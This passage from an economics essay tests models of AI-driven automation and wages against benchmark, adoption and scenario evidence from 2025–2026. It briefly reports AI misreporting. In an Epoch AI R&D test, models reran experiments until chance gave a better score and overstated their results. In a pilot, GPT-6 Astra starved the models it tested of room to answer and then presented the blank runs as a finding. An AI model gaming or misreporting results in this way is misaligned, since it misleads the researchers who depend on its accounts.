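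These indicators match the model only loosely. In the basic version, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it, so a benchmark and an adoption survey would show the same level of automation. In practice, their results differ widely. Wages in the model also depend on the economy's whole stock of machines, not only on AI investment.

### Whether human-only tasks run out

In late 2026, AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this gap a "growing chasm". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in their first tests of long, messy projects, leading AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

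In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reported a similar result. They asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of refining an AI model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method still failed to match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a good idea.

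The same pattern appears in more ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models jobs that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The best two models met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, which was not enough for Epoch to accept any of the work without revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blanks as a key finding about those models' abilities.

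Failures like these show roughly where the automation index stands, but not whether the complexity of human work has a maximum. Any set of tests has a hardest task, and machines could pass or fail it whether or not such a maximum exists. If they fail, they may not have reached that level of complexity yet. If they pass, there may be harder tasks outside the tests.

Testers also tend to drop tasks that have become easy. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, AI will continue to fail tests until it has mastered every human task.

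Existing tests also cover little of the economy. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American job tasks and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, where the benchmarks reached 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

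Even a complete record of automation would not show for a long time which scenario the economy is following. Suppose the business-as-usual scenario lacked the hardest 5 percent of the tasks that only humans can do at the start. Machines would then take over the last human task after about 300 years. But over the first 50 years, the share of tasks that only humans can do would shrink by an average of 1.07 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and no one can measure automation precisely enough to detect that difference. Until machines have learned to do everything, testing cannot establish that the tail of ever harder tasks ends, and it can never confirm that the tail is endless.

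Some evidence supports the other kind of tail, in which society keeps machines out of work they could do. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They give these as examples of institutions blocking progress and want the institutions to change.

### How fast machines are taking over

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring the pace of automation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can do from start to finish. It uses real freelance projects from Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index contains 240 projects together worth more than $144,000. The median project took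 a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared, and on 16.1 percent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3 percent. The share of projects at which the best AI fails therefore fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent in about 13 months. Expressed in the same way as the model's rate of automation, λg, this is

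ln(97.5 ÷ 58.7) × 12/13 ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent a year. The threshold above which wages collapse despite an endless tail is 18 percent.

However, this figure is not an estimate of λg. The index weights every project equally, whereas λg refers to a share of all the work in the economy. Every project also ends in a computer file, so the index includes no nursing, cooking or construction, and little of the work of running an organization.

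The rate also depends heavily on one model. The next-best score that Anthropic lists is 21.3 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, which would make the rate about 20 percent a year. Changes in the test setup also contributed to the rate. By July, a second AI agent was inspecting each piece of work as a demanding client would and sending it back for correction. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models.

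A project is also much larger than an atomistic task. Suppose that each project combines 20 random tasks and that an agent succeeds only if it can do all 20. The two scores would then imply that the share of these tasks that AI cannot do fell from about 17 percent to 4 percent, a rate of about 125 percent a year. So the implied rate can vary greatly with how one divides up the work.

A proper estimate would require ranking tasks by how hard they are for machines, and there is no simple way to do this with the index. In programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but according to 新智元, this relationship does not hold on the index.

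Progress is probably less steady than Korinek and Suh assume. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI evaluator METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

METR's measure of capability is not the same as the model's index. But if the index grew twice as fast, the rate of automation, λg, would also double, however thick the tail is. In the business-as-usual scenario, the rate would increase from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, and wages would rise faster. An economy already automating at 9 percent a year would reach the threshold for a wage collapse.

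### What has happened at work

Businesses have handed far less work to AI than its test scores might suggest. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18 percent of American firms used AI. These were mostly larger firms and accounted for 32 percent of employment. Other surveys give much higher figures. Orrell (2026) reports in *The Daily Scrape* that the World Bank found 42.7 percent of American firms using AI, and that an international survey of executives put the figure at 78 percent.

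These numbers don't measure how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it about 10 percent of the times they did those tasks. AI therefore had a part in about 1.4 percent of the work. In half to three-quarters of Claude use, people delegate a task rather than work on it with the AI. If this holds for AI use in general, AI had taken over at most about 1 percent of human work since 2024, or roughly half a percent a year.

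The estimated rate is below the 1 percent a year assumed in the business-as-usual scenario. It may be too low because it leaves out tasks for which people rarely use AI, excludes automation by other machines, and relies partly on data from late 2025. Even so, it is about a hundredth of the rate from the Remote Labor Index, a gap that shows how far the use of AI can lag behind its ability.

Part of the lag comes from the time organizations need to change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to limit AI's effects more than the technology does. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields trails its invention by decades. But general-purpose AI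 doesn't need a new factory in each industry, so the delay could be shorter in office work.

Effects on jobs and pay have been small. In the executive survey that Orrell describes, firms reported almost no net change in employment from AI over the previous three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. More than 40 percent expected AI to raise or lower their number of employees. Korinek and colleagues describe the labor-market effects so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on whether AI has hurt starting wages in the occupations most exposed to it.

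These figures count against the fastest of the 2023 scenarios, which reaches AGI in five years. If those five years had begun when Korinek's article appeared in December 2023, wages in the model would be collapsing around the end of 2026. The figures are much weaker evidence against a later collapse. Wages also rise at first in the 20-year scenario, and nearly all the differences between Korinek and colleagues' newer scenarios appear after 2027, so a quiet labor market in 2026 is consistent with either AI whose effects stay modest or AI that is about to transform the economy.

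### Whether capital keeps up

American executives in the survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, and AI chip capacity is growing quickly. But rapid growth in one kind of equipment does not show that the economy has enough machines in total to keep labor scarce.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, deals with this question over a shorter period. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which makes Claude and has a commercial interest in how important people expect AI to become. The estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks comes from records of Claude use. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and in one of its scenarios AI makes very little difference.

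The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can take over or assist with their tasks. AI does not affect the tasks of the second group, which includes electricians and construction workers. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for jobs in the second group, which takes time, and their wages adjust slowly.

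Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects by 2030, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. In the modest scenario, AI is involved in 4 percent of the economy's work by 2030. It replaces a worker in half of those cases, and one new human task appears for every two that AI automates. AI's share of involvement is 12 percent in the substantial scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI also replaces workers in nine out of ten cases, and no new human tasks appear.

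| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
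| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain little even though the average wage rises. Fewer people have jobs, so total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers lose much more if their pay adjusts quickly. With fully flexible wages, almost all of them keep working but earn 42 percent less than they would without AI.

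The average wage depends on how much investors add to the capital stock when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brings forth 3 percent more capital. They also ran the scenarios with other values:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
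| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, AI takes over workers' tasks, but there are too few machines to make the remaining workers much more productive. This is the race between automation and capital from the 2024 paper. The main assumption of 3 percent is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build and is financed by investors around the world. If power plants or chip factories take longer to build, the result could be closer to the first row.

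A sharp rise in the return on capital together with falling average wages would suggest that automation was outpacing investment. In the extreme scenario, the return rises from 6.5 percent to 8.3 percent a year under the main assumption, and to 10.3 percent when capital is scarcest.

One can also convert these scenarios into the 2024 model's rate of automation. Between mid-2026 and 2030, AI reduces the work left to people, net of new human tasks, by about 0.2 percent a year in the modest scenario, 1.8 percent in the substantial one and 8.6 percent in the extreme one. The business-as-usual rate of 1 percent falls between the modest and substantial rates. In the last year of the extreme scenario, the rate is about 15 percent, not far below the 18 percent threshold. But that threshold applies to the long run, when capital has had time to grow. In the scenarios with scarce capital, average wages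 can fall below their no-AI path at much lower rates if automation speeds up suddenly, as in the 2024 paper's bout of automation.

The newer scenarios don't show whether human-only tasks will eventually run out, because they stop in 2030 and assume that people will keep doing physical work. Unlike the 2023 scenarios, they also have no probabilities attached. Korinek and colleagues chose the early end date largely because they do not model rapid advances in robotics. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Success in a simulation is far from rewiring a house, but it makes it less safe to assume that physical work will stay with people after 2030.
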